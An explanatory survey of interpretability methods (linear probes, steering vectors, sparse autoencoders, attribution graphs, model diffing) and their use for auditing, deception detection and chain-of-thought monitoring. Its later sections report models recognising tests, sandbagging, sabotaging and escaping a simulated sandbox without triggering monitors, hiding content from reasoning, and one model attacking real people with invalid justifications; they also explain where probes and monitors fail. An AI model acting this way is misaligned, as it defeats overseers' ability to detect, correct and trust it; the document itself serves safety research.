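# Interpretability for feedback, inner alignment and auditing of AI systems

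## How researchers look inside a model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained model computes between its input and its output. It is needed because developers build models through a training process, which adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers do not have to understand the mechanisms that result, and in almost all cases they don't. Most testing is black-box, meaning the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods also use the weights or the activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text.

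A model's answers can be a misleading guide to the information it contains. Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that language-model assistants produced more falsehoods when the prompt contained the biography of a less educated user. Presumably the biography changed the models' answers but not the information stored in them. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites this finding as one reason to look for a record of truth and falsehood inside the model. This section uses a simple sentence from that paper's experiments, "The city of Chicago is in Canada," to illustrate each tool below.

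### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a way that helps researchers analyze its parts. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers). Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that what the model has computed about "Chicago" can reach the end of a sentence. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a bank of artificial neurons, processes each position separately.

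Neither part replaces the vector. Each takes its input from it and adds a result back in:

*vector after a layer = vector before it + attention's result + MLP's result*

This running total is called the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Information stays in it until a later layer removes it. After the last layer, a step called the unembedding converts the stream at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token.

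Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. A ten-token sentence therefore produces about 1.3 million unlabeled numbers in the stream.

### One false sentence, six tools

Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models two solved examples, then the Chicago sentence, then the words "This statement is:". They used patching to find where the model works out its answer. They first ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the sentence true, and saved the activations. Then they reran the Chicago prompt many times, each time overwriting a single activation with its Toronto counterpart. If the output moves from FALSE toward TRUE, the overwritten activation carries something the answer depends on. In LLaMA-2-13B, the activations that mattered were at the city's name, at the end of the sentence and its full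 stop, and at the point where the model gives its answer. The activations at the name probably store which city it is. Information about the whole statement collects at the full stop, and Marks and Tegmark guessed that this included whether the statement is true.

**The logit lens** applies the unembedding early, as if the model had stopped at a middle layer, and returns a list of words. When Marks and Tegmark applied it to the activations that carry the answer, they got words for the verdict, such as "true" and "TRUE". The lens captures only an activation's direct effect on the output and misses its effect through later layers. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, first fits a correction for each layer that approximates how its activations affect the final ones. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put made-up facts into the prompt of Qwen3-8B.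 They counted how often words like "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers while the model processed an answer that took the fact as true. These words appeared much more often than they did with no fact in the prompt. A list of words is still a crude readout, and natural language autoencoders are designed to produce whole sentences instead.

**A linear probe** returns a single number. Researchers collect statements with known labels, record the activation over each full stop, and fit one weight per dimension so that true and false statements come apart:

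*score = w₁(h₁ − μ₁) + w₂(h₂ − μ₂) + … + w_d(h_d − μ_d)*

Here *h* is the activation, *μ* the average activation over the training statements and *w* the fitted weights. The probe classifies a statement as "true" if its score is above a threshold, usually zero, and "false" otherwise. Many researchers first convert the score to a probability with a logistic function, so a threshold of zero becomes 0.5.

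A probe can also reveal a difference that doesn't show up in behaviour. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave models false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. Some models got the fact in their prompt, while others were fine-tuned, or trained further, on documents written as if it were true. Both kinds used the fact in related tasks. But the prompted models still represented the false claims differently from genuine knowledge, while the fine-tuned models represented them much like true ones unless the claim flatly contradicted basic knowledge.

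A probe may not detect what its label names, because the researcher chooses the label and the fitting procedure uses any pattern that matches it. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, the probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. But on negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 got nearly every answer backwards. They would classify "The city of Chicago is not in Canada" as false, for example. These probes may have detected whether the city and the country go together, which the word "not" leaves unchanged. The problem disappeared by the middle layers for these simple facts, but for arithmetic and for counting over longer lists, a usable truth direction appeared only in later layers.

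**A steering vector** uses the same labelled statements to change the computation. The simplest recipe is a subtraction:

*v = mean activation on true statements − mean activation on false statements*

Adding the vector *v* to the activations at the end of the Chicago sentence should make the model treat the sentence as true. Marks and Tegmark scored this effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. They built the vector from sentences about cities and their negations, then tested it on statements about Spanish vocabulary. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding the vector to false statements scored 0.85, and subtracting it from true statements scored 0.97. The software toolkit in *MURANO* (2026) reproduces the experiment with scores of 0.88 and 0.98, so the result is solid, at least for short factual sentences and a 2023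 model.

**A sparse autoencoder**, or SAE, removes the need to name the concept in advance. Researchers want this because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, though how often is in dispute. The usual explanation is superposition: a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, and gets away with it because few concepts are present at once. An SAE is a small two-layer network that tries to undo the overlap:

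*f = ReLU(h·W_enc + b_enc)*, then *ĥ = f·W_dec + b_dec*

The encoder turns the activation *h* into a much longer list of features *f*, using ReLU to set negative values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as *ĥ*. Training penalises both the error in *ĥ* and the number of active features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) usefully treats the learned features as a set of linear probes without known labels.

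For the Chicago sentence, an SAE returns a short list of numbered features and how strongly each is active. The SAE used in *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) expands 2,560 numbers into 16,384 features, of which about eleven were active per prompt. Someone then has to work out what each feature stands for, usually from the texts that activate it most, and this is easy to get wrong. One feature in that study fired on 9% of paradoxes and on no other kind of prompt, but the author chose and displayed it using the same 85 examples, and calls it a correlational candidate. Rebuilding the original numbers from the features also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which an SAE with 16 million features replaced part of GPT-4, and the model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth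 of the computing power.

**An attribution graph** shows the steps between a model's input and its output. For the Chicago sentence, it would run from features for the city and the country, through whatever comparison the model makes, to the output FALSE. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a related case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The researchers trained a replacement for the model's MLP neurons, made of 30 million sparse features. They kept the original attention patterns and added "error nodes" for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce. For this prompt, they computed how strongly each active feature affected later features and the answer, dropped the weak links, and grouped related features by hand. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another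 directly from Dallas to Austin.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento. They got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Grouping features by hand is slow, but language models can now do much of it. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used them to recover the middle step in 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas one.

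**A model diff** compares two versions of a model to find what training changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a way to find what a model was fine-tuned on without using the training documents or prompts about their subject. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the differences between their activations at the first five tokens. They decoded the result into words and also used it as a steering vector. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary" and the steered text turned into recipes. An AI agent with access to these results was over 30 times better at identifying the details of the training than agents that could only prompt the models.

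That figure overstates how well the method works. The traces are probably overfitting to very uniform training data, and mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of them. Comparing models that do not share a base model is harder because their activations do not correspond. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B using a crosscoder, an SAE variant that learns one set of features for both.

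### Reading a property and showing that it matters

An accurate probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues note that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses for other experiments to confirm.

A direction can classify statements well but steer the model poorly. Marks and Tegmark compared their difference-of-means direction with one from logistic regression, the standard way to fit a probe. The two classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but as steering vectors in LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.85 and the logistic regression direction 0.33. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B the scores were closer, at 0.81 and 0.61. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a starker case in the language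 model Minerva-7B. A probe distinguished true premises from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77. Deleting the probe's direction from the activations restored the true answer in none of the 25 prompts where the model had suppressed it, while deleting a different direction, one tied to the false word, restored it in 11.

Researchers test whether a direction in a model's activations affects its output by patching, steering or deleting it. Even if it does, they can be wrong about what the direction represents. For example, Marks and Tegmark built a vector from text that differed only in how probable its last token was and contained no true or false statements. The vector scored 0.70 at making LLaMA-2-13B label false statements TRUE, though probes trained on the same text were poor at telling truth from falsehood. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this result. A more demanding experiment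 compares the output with a known right answer. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes one for birth years in Llama-2-7B, which replaces one person's value along the candidate direction with another person's and checks whether the predicted decade moves to that of the second person.

A monitor that flags activations for human review can rely on a correlation alone, as long as the correlation holds on the texts it will meet. For example, Sharkey and colleagues note that a detector that cannot distinguish recognising deception from producing it will still catch a model producing it. Changing a model's behaviour is harder. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that domain-specific truth directions steered a model much better than a general one, and suggests that general directions may be enough only for monitoring.

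### What alignment researchers want from these tools

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. Researchers divide it into outer alignment, which is choosing a training objective that captures what the designers want, and inner alignment, which is getting the model to learn the objective its training was meant to teach.

A model might be rewarded whenever human raters mark its statements as true. If the raters share a misconception, the reward favours a falsehood, which is a failure of outer alignment. Inner alignment could fail even if the raters never made a mistake. If the true answer to every training question were also what most people believe, a model that learned to repeat common belief would earn full reward, and its answers would look truthful until it met a question where common belief is wrong. Probes have the same weakness. Marks and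 Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

During training, developers could use white-box tools to give a model feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer. They could also check whether the model has learned the intended objective. Auditors could use these tools to search a finished model for hidden objectives or unwanted behaviour that ordinary tests had missed.

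Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, described these hopes in November 2019, before most of the tools existed. His post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, covered the thinking of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Hubinger warned that it was an interpretation and might not match what Olah believed. Olah put auditing first, which included checking the learned objective. Developers would inspect the model before release, and if it had learned a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they would discard it and train again. Olah's team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher would tamper with an image classifier, for example so that it labelled pictures of a dog and a cat together as rifles. Another had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's mistakes.

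The third item on Olah's list was feedback on a model's process, much as teachers ask students to show their work. Hubinger suggested that model diffing could let an overseer follow how a model changes during training. Two more ambitious items on the list were designing models deliberately, based on an understanding of why they work, and "microscope AI", in which people study what a model has learned but never let it act. Olah thought microscope AI was unlikely to be competitive.

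In Hubinger's account, auditing would help as long as the model was not actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools. Using these tools for feedback carried a risk that Olah and coauthors had described earlier, which is that a model trained to look right to the tools may not actually be right.

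## Which alignment tasks need a look inside

Developers judge a model mostly by its answers, and two very different models can give the same answers. Imagine one model that does what its developers intend in every situation, and another that does so only when it recognises a test. If the second model recognises every test, developers can't tell the two apart by their test scores. The models differ in how they reach their answers, and developers might find that difference with white-box tools before the second model does any harm.

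Current models often suspect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. A model can suspect a test and behave the same way regardless, so this figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 was faking good behaviour. But it does make the model's good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how it behaves outside them.

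None of this proves that white-box tools would do better. Many alignment tasks have a black-box method that works fairly well and uses fewer resources.

### How to judge a task

*Impact stories for model internals*, an exercise from a 2023 workshop for AI researchers, suggests asking three questions about any proposed use of a model's internals: how much a human would have to understand, how rigorous or complete the analysis would have to be, and whether some other method could do the job. For example, finding out whether a model plans ahead probably requires understanding part of its computation, but finding an input that makes it misbehave may not require any understanding, because an automated search can find one.

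Suppose a developer worries that a model has become good at manipulating people. A white-box test would identify how simpler models represent social reasoning internally, then look for the same pattern in this model. A black-box test would fine-tune a copy of the model to be manipulative and measure how well it manipulates. Fine-tuning is hard to improve on as a test of this ability, since it can reveal skill that the model does not normally show. It is much less useful for finding out whether the original model is inclined to manipulate anyone, because fine-tuning changes that inclination.

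The exercise also lists reasons why looking at a model's internals might help. Internals contain far more information than the model's answers, which makes it harder for the model to hide something. They might reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. White-box methods may also fail in different cases from black-box ones, so using both could catch more problems. The exercise offers these reasons as possibilities and does not claim that they hold for any known application.

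The table applies the same questions to six alignment tasks.

| Task | Question | How reliable the tool must be | Black-box rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting deception | Is the model misleading someone right now? | Few false alarms, because the tool runs all the time; it can miss some cases if other monitors catch them | A second language model that reads the first one's actions and written reasoning |
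| Auditing objectives | Does the model have an objective it is hiding? | Modest for a lead that auditors can confirm another way; very high for clearing the model | Interviews, staged chances to misbehave, fine-tuning the model to be more forthcoming |
| Finding rare failures | Does some unusual input trigger harmful behaviour? | Modest, because running the model on the input settles the matter; very high for showing that no such input exists | Automated prompting on a large scale |
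| Verifying goals | Did the model learn the intended objective, or one that merely matched it in training? | Very high, because the answer has to hold in situations that nobody tested | Tests in which the two objectives call for different actions |
| Explaining incidents | Why did the model take this harmful action? | High enough to favour one explanation of a single case over the others | Reading the written reasoning, rerunning the incident with details changed |
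| Giving feedback | Is training teaching the model to do well for the right reasons? | Accurate even while training puts pressure on the tool | Better training data or a better reward |

Requirements also depend on when the tool runs. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 10,000 false alarms on a million harmless actions, but an auditor who spends weeks on one model has time to follow up a few dozen false leads. Researchers disagree about whether to use white-box tools for feedback during training or only for audits.

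### Finding one fault and ruling out every fault

Showing that a model has no faults is much harder than showing that it has one, because a single confirmed example is enough to establish a fault, while ruling out faults requires a search that would have found any that existed.

Suppose auditors believe there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. Their tool detects half of all hidden objectives and gives a false alarm on 1% of models without one. If the tool raises an alarm, the chance that the model has a hidden objective jumps to about 85%:

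*(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85*

If the tool raises no alarm, the chance that the model has a hidden objective falls only from 10% to about 5%. To lower it to 0.1%, the tool would have to detect about 99% of hidden objectives. The auditors would also have to know that its detection rate is this high, and they can usually measure that rate only on models in which someone has planted an objective.

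Black-box tests have the same problem. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300 (at 95% confidence). Even that limit covers only inputs like those in the tests, and it is of little use if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety documentation for that model, the company added a similar caution that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

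The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Its example is a model that introduces a security hole into important monitoring code. The developer should raise the alarm and look for the same problem elsewhere if the model was scheming, but an ordinary fix may be enough if it was confused. Investigators can gather evidence for and against each explanation of this one act without explaining the rest of the model.

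They can also rule out scheming in this one case by finding a harmless cause and checking that it accounts for what happened. That wouldn't show that the model has no hidden objective, because a model with one can still make honest mistakes.

### Nanda's list and Google DeepMind's selection

In 2022 Neel Nanda, who now leads the Google DeepMind team, published a list of about 20 ways in which interpretability might reduce the risks from AI. He collected arguments he had heard and did not rank them by importance. One was that understanding how models work could help researchers predict future systems, much as scientific laws help predict cases not yet observed. Another was auditing for deception, which Nanda thought required much less than a full audit because researchers might manage it by examining random parts of a model. He also included Olah's idea of microscope AI.

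In late 2025 Nanda's team published a shorter selection of uses, with a stricter standard for what to include. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that researchers can test on today's models. Other interpretability researchers dispute this change. The team thinks interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights, including unexpected ones, but poor at giving complete or precise explanations. So it chose uses that don't need a complete explanation, and looked for places where standard methods fail.

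One of these is explaining suspicious behaviour, as in the security-hole example. Another is helping other safety work. For instance, if a model detects that it is being tested, researchers could use a steering vector to suppress that detection and see how the model then behaves. They could also use model diffing to find out what safety training changed. Google DeepMind sees this as a way to give safety researchers better feedback on their methods.

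The team also wants to prevent very harmful actions by models that may be misaligned. Probes are attractive for this because they reuse numbers the model has already calculated, so they need very little extra compute. They could check everything and pass suspicious cases to a slower monitor that uses more compute. White-box methods might also reveal sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can.

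The team's selection includes using internals to influence training, but with more reservations. A developer would have to change its training systems considerably, and the method would have to beat "just get better data", which the team calls an extremely strong baseline. The team thinks strong enough training pressure would break any such method. It is most hopeful about gentle interventions that nudge a model toward one of two solutions when it could easily learn either.

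### Segerie's objections

The best-known attack on these hopes, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), came between the two lists. Segerie went through Nanda's list and rejected most of it. The general complaint was that anything someone wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. If Google DeepMind announced that it had caught a GPT-style model deceiving people, Segerie expected that ordinary prompting would have contributed more to the discovery than interpretability.

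Segerie was also unconvinced by Nanda's argument about prediction. Researchers had noticed sudden jumps in ability during training by measuring behaviour, and only afterwards looked inside the models to explain them. Segerie asked for counterexamples in which the internal analysis came first.

Segerie did not see how examining random parts of a model would help against deception. One well-known study had reverse-engineered how GPT-2 predicts which name comes next in a sentence, but this revealed nothing about whether a model is deceptive. Segerie also cited Hubinger's scale of eight levels of interpretability, on which the field had reached level two and only the top two levels would help against deception.

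Hubinger, whom Segerie quoted, raised a deeper problem. A model can be deceptive without thinking about deception. A robot that cleans a factory does not plan what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, but could still take the chance if one came along. An auditor who searched its activations before then would find no such plan, because the model would not have formed one yet.

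Segerie was most confident in criticising "enumerative safety", the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking the list for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a model that would use them or to one that only recognises them in photographs. Segerie compared checking features individually to judging whether an object is dangerous from its individual atoms. The abilities that matter, such as hacking or flattery, involve many features. Some may not be entirely inside the model, since a model can look up instructions elsewhere and follow them.

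This last criticism still seems right, since a list of parts does not show what the parts do together.

Other objections have held up less well. Segerie has since conceded that some of the post's claims are out of date, and now sees more promise in the field, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and steering methods. The experiments on narrow fine-tuning, where white-box access clearly helped, partly counter the general complaint, though the traces in those models were unusually obvious. Defenders of interpretability also replied that nobody can list the uses of a scientific advance before it happens, and that black-box methods of catching deception may be even harder than interpretability.

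### Nanda's argument about reliability

By 2025 Nanda had given up one of the field's main hopes, that interpretability would lead to highly reliable safeguards. Many researchers had seen it as a realistic path to such safeguards, and perhaps the only one, because they thought a sophisticated deceptive model could easily say whatever people wanted to hear, but faking its internal computation would be much harder. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar case in "The Urgency of Interpretability". He suggested, for example, that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) systematically instead of discovering them one at a time.

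Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, replied that this argument holds black-box methods to a standard that interpretability cannot meet either. Interpretability tools make errors, and superposition makes their results harder to trust. Researchers usually have no correct answer to compare an explanation with. If they find no sign of deception, they cannot easily tell whether there was none or they missed it.

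The claim is narrower than the title suggests, because it concerns superintelligent systems and current research methods. Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that black-box methods can reach that standard either. He is unsure how far large numbers of AI researchers could advance the field, and he does not rule out a breakthrough.

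Nanda's alternative is a portfolio of imperfect defences. If two monitors each miss 20% of harmful actions and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 4%. If they miss the same actions, the second monitor adds nothing. White-box tools are therefore useful in such a portfolio to the extent that they fail in different cases from the other methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described himself as a big convert to probes, a simple and boring technique that works.

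One commenter on the post objected that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it covered. Nanda added that current explanations can let in unexplained behaviour through the exact values of the features.

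A more optimistic commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* thought that complete coverage was unnecessary. If each generation of models helps build the next, developers may only need to know whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. That is easier to measure, but the approach only works if the measurement tracks deception even in models that are good at hiding it.

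Another objection was that asking a model about its goals, a black-box method, may work better in research papers than on real products. Companies train their products hard to sound friendly, while the experimental models in papers have had much less of this training. A product's internals may therefore reveal more about its goals than its answers do. Nanda agreed in principle, but said he had tried to suggest black-box methods that could still work despite this training.

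He had also said that monitoring written reasoning was an easier first choice than interpretability for early powerful systems. A researcher who works on controlling untrusted models doubted this would last, because future models might reason in a form that people cannot read.

### Written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide

Most advanced models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Another model can read it for signs of bad intent. This is the main black-box alternative to white-box monitoring, and a good one. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that it outperformed monitoring actions alone in practical settings. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere, recommended investing in the method but warned that it might be fragile.

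Monitoring a model's written reasoning works partly because models have needed to write out their reasoning. Nanda reasoned that on tasks at the limit of its ability, a model probably has to write down intermediate steps, so important information ends up where a monitor can read it. This reason weakens as models become able to work out more without writing.

AISI measured this with mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing out their working. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested had solved problems of about 6 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the model took.

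Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. Forkast, a trade publication, reports OpenAI's scores for this ability as 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. AISI found a similar trend when it told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning, though the models still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often models do this without instructions.

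OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and Astra violated security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The evidence is therefore mainly about what Astra can do under instruction, but OpenAI still concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

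Monitoring of actions has weakened too. AISI had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

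Readable reasoning can still be a poor account of why a model acted. In July 2026 an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people outside the test it was taking. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A monitor that accepted the model's written justifications would have misjudged the attacks.

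Models will probably keep getting harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. These two abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

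Changes in model architecture could speed this up. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, relays a report that a new technique made Astra's reasoning less transparent. OpenAI disputes the report. Redwood Research has proposed that companies publish independently verified figures on how much step-by-step computation their models can do without producing readable text.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. White-box tools therefore add the most when a harmful act is simple enough for a model to work out without writing anything down.

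## Detecting deception

The usual white-box tool for detecting deception is a linear probe. Probes are fairly easy to build but much harder to test, because researchers need examples in which they know that the model was being deceptive.

### What counts as deception

A model that answers "Chicago is in Canada" may be deceiving the user, making a mistake or playing a character, and its words are the same in each case.

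Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. This excludes mistakes and reflexes. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. Changing the audience can help tell the two apart. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it is probably not thinking about the owner's beliefs. The AI risks that concern Smith and colleagues are more like the bluff, such as a model doing badly on a test because it reasons that a low score will get it released.

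Role-play is harder to classify. An actor who says false things to an audience that expects fiction deceives nobody. If a prompt tells a model to play a dishonest employee, the model might be trying to mislead the user, or it might just be following the instruction.

Many researchers avoid the question of intent by detecting lies instead. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. To find out what a model believes, researchers usually ask it the same question in a neutral setting. If it says that Chicago is in the United States in the neutral setting, but in Canada under pressure, they label the second answer a lie. If it says Canada both times, they label the answer an error. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) used this method to separate honesty from accuracy, and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

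This definition includes some statements that deceive nobody. EleutherAI, a research group that competed in a lie-detection contest in July 2026, gives the example of an answer that starts with a warning that it will be deceptive and then gives Ankara's location as Luxembourg. The definition also excludes some real deception, such as a report that misleads by omission.

### Building a probe

A well-known design comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the design at UK AISI and tested it on newer models.

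Each pair of training examples uses a short factual statement, once after instructions to be honest and once after instructions to deceive. The researchers cut off the last five words of the statement and record the activations at the last five tokens that remain. The statement is the same in both examples, so any difference in the activations has to come from the instructions.

The probe reads a single layer. Nobody can say in advance which layer will work best, so Cooney and colleagues tried several and chose between them using a separate set of lies. They then fitted the probe's weights. In logistic regression, the penalty for an example with score *s* is

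*log(1 + e^(−ys))*

where *y* is +1 for a deceptive example and −1 for an honest one. A deceptive example that scores 3 costs only 0.05, while one that scores −3 costs 3.05, so the fitting mostly corrects confident mistakes.

To score a new answer, the researchers average the probe's scores over its *T* tokens, leaving out any written reasoning:

*S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T*

Averaging over tokens may hide a single false clause in a long, otherwise honest answer. Cooney and colleagues' own Did-You-Lie probe uses the activations at a single token. They ask a model which country a famous city is in, with instructions to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and keep denying it. Then they ask whether it lied, and train the probe on the activations at its "yes" or "no". The probe therefore has to learn what distinguishes a false "no" from a true one.

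The last step, setting the threshold, requires no examples of lying. The researchers run the probe on ordinary conversations and choose the score that only 1% of answers exceed. This fixes the false-alarm rate at 1%, but only for conversations like the ones they used.

Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. They also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate.

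Cooney and colleagues found an error in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across conversations, instead of the average score of each answer. When they corrected this, the share of deceptive answers caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROC is unaffected because it does not depend on a threshold.

### Lies unlike the training examples

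A useful detector has to catch kinds of lies that its builders did not think to include. Liars' Bench tests this with lies that models tell because of a prompt and lies that they learned in training. Cooney and colleagues report that in many of its settings, Goldowsky-Dill's probe had a balanced accuracy close to chance. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so chance is 0.5.)

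In November 2025, Anthropic researchers compared lie-detection methods on five sets of tests and found that simple methods did best. According to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of that work, asking a model to classify its own statements gave AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88. Even models trained to lie could recognise their lies when asked separately. Probes like Goldowsky-Dill's did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

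Cooney and colleagues tested whether this was a problem with more capable models in general, using probes on 31 open models, from 2 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, that were instructed to lie. The probes worked better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 model organisms to hide something. One behaves as if it knows the user is a woman, and uses feminine endings when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender if asked.

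On these models, the median balanced accuracy of Goldowsky-Dill's probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and that of the Did-You-Lie probe from 0.81 to 0.65. Part of the problem was that the threshold, taken from ordinary conversations, was in the wrong place. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so they ranked lies above honest answers more often than not.

EleutherAI tested five linear probes on a wide range of deception datasets, and each did worse than guessing on at least one dataset, giving honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones. This could happen if models have no single internal signal for deception. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo et al., 2025) found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that encode deception, depending on the model. A probe that uses one direction may pick up a signal that accompanies lying in its training examples but honesty elsewhere.

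Fine-tuned lie detectors share this weakness with linear probes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned whole language models to classify their own lies. The AUROC reached 0.95 on the kinds of lies used in training but only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. Training on false claims of inability in one task improved detection in a chess task where models played badly on purpose, but training on factual lies did not improve detection in role-play. The detectors seem to have learned features of particular settings.

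### The problem of labelling deception

When a detector fails on new examples, the detector may be bad or the examples may not be lies. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers often cannot tell which, because labelling an answer as deceptive means making a claim about what the model believed and wanted.

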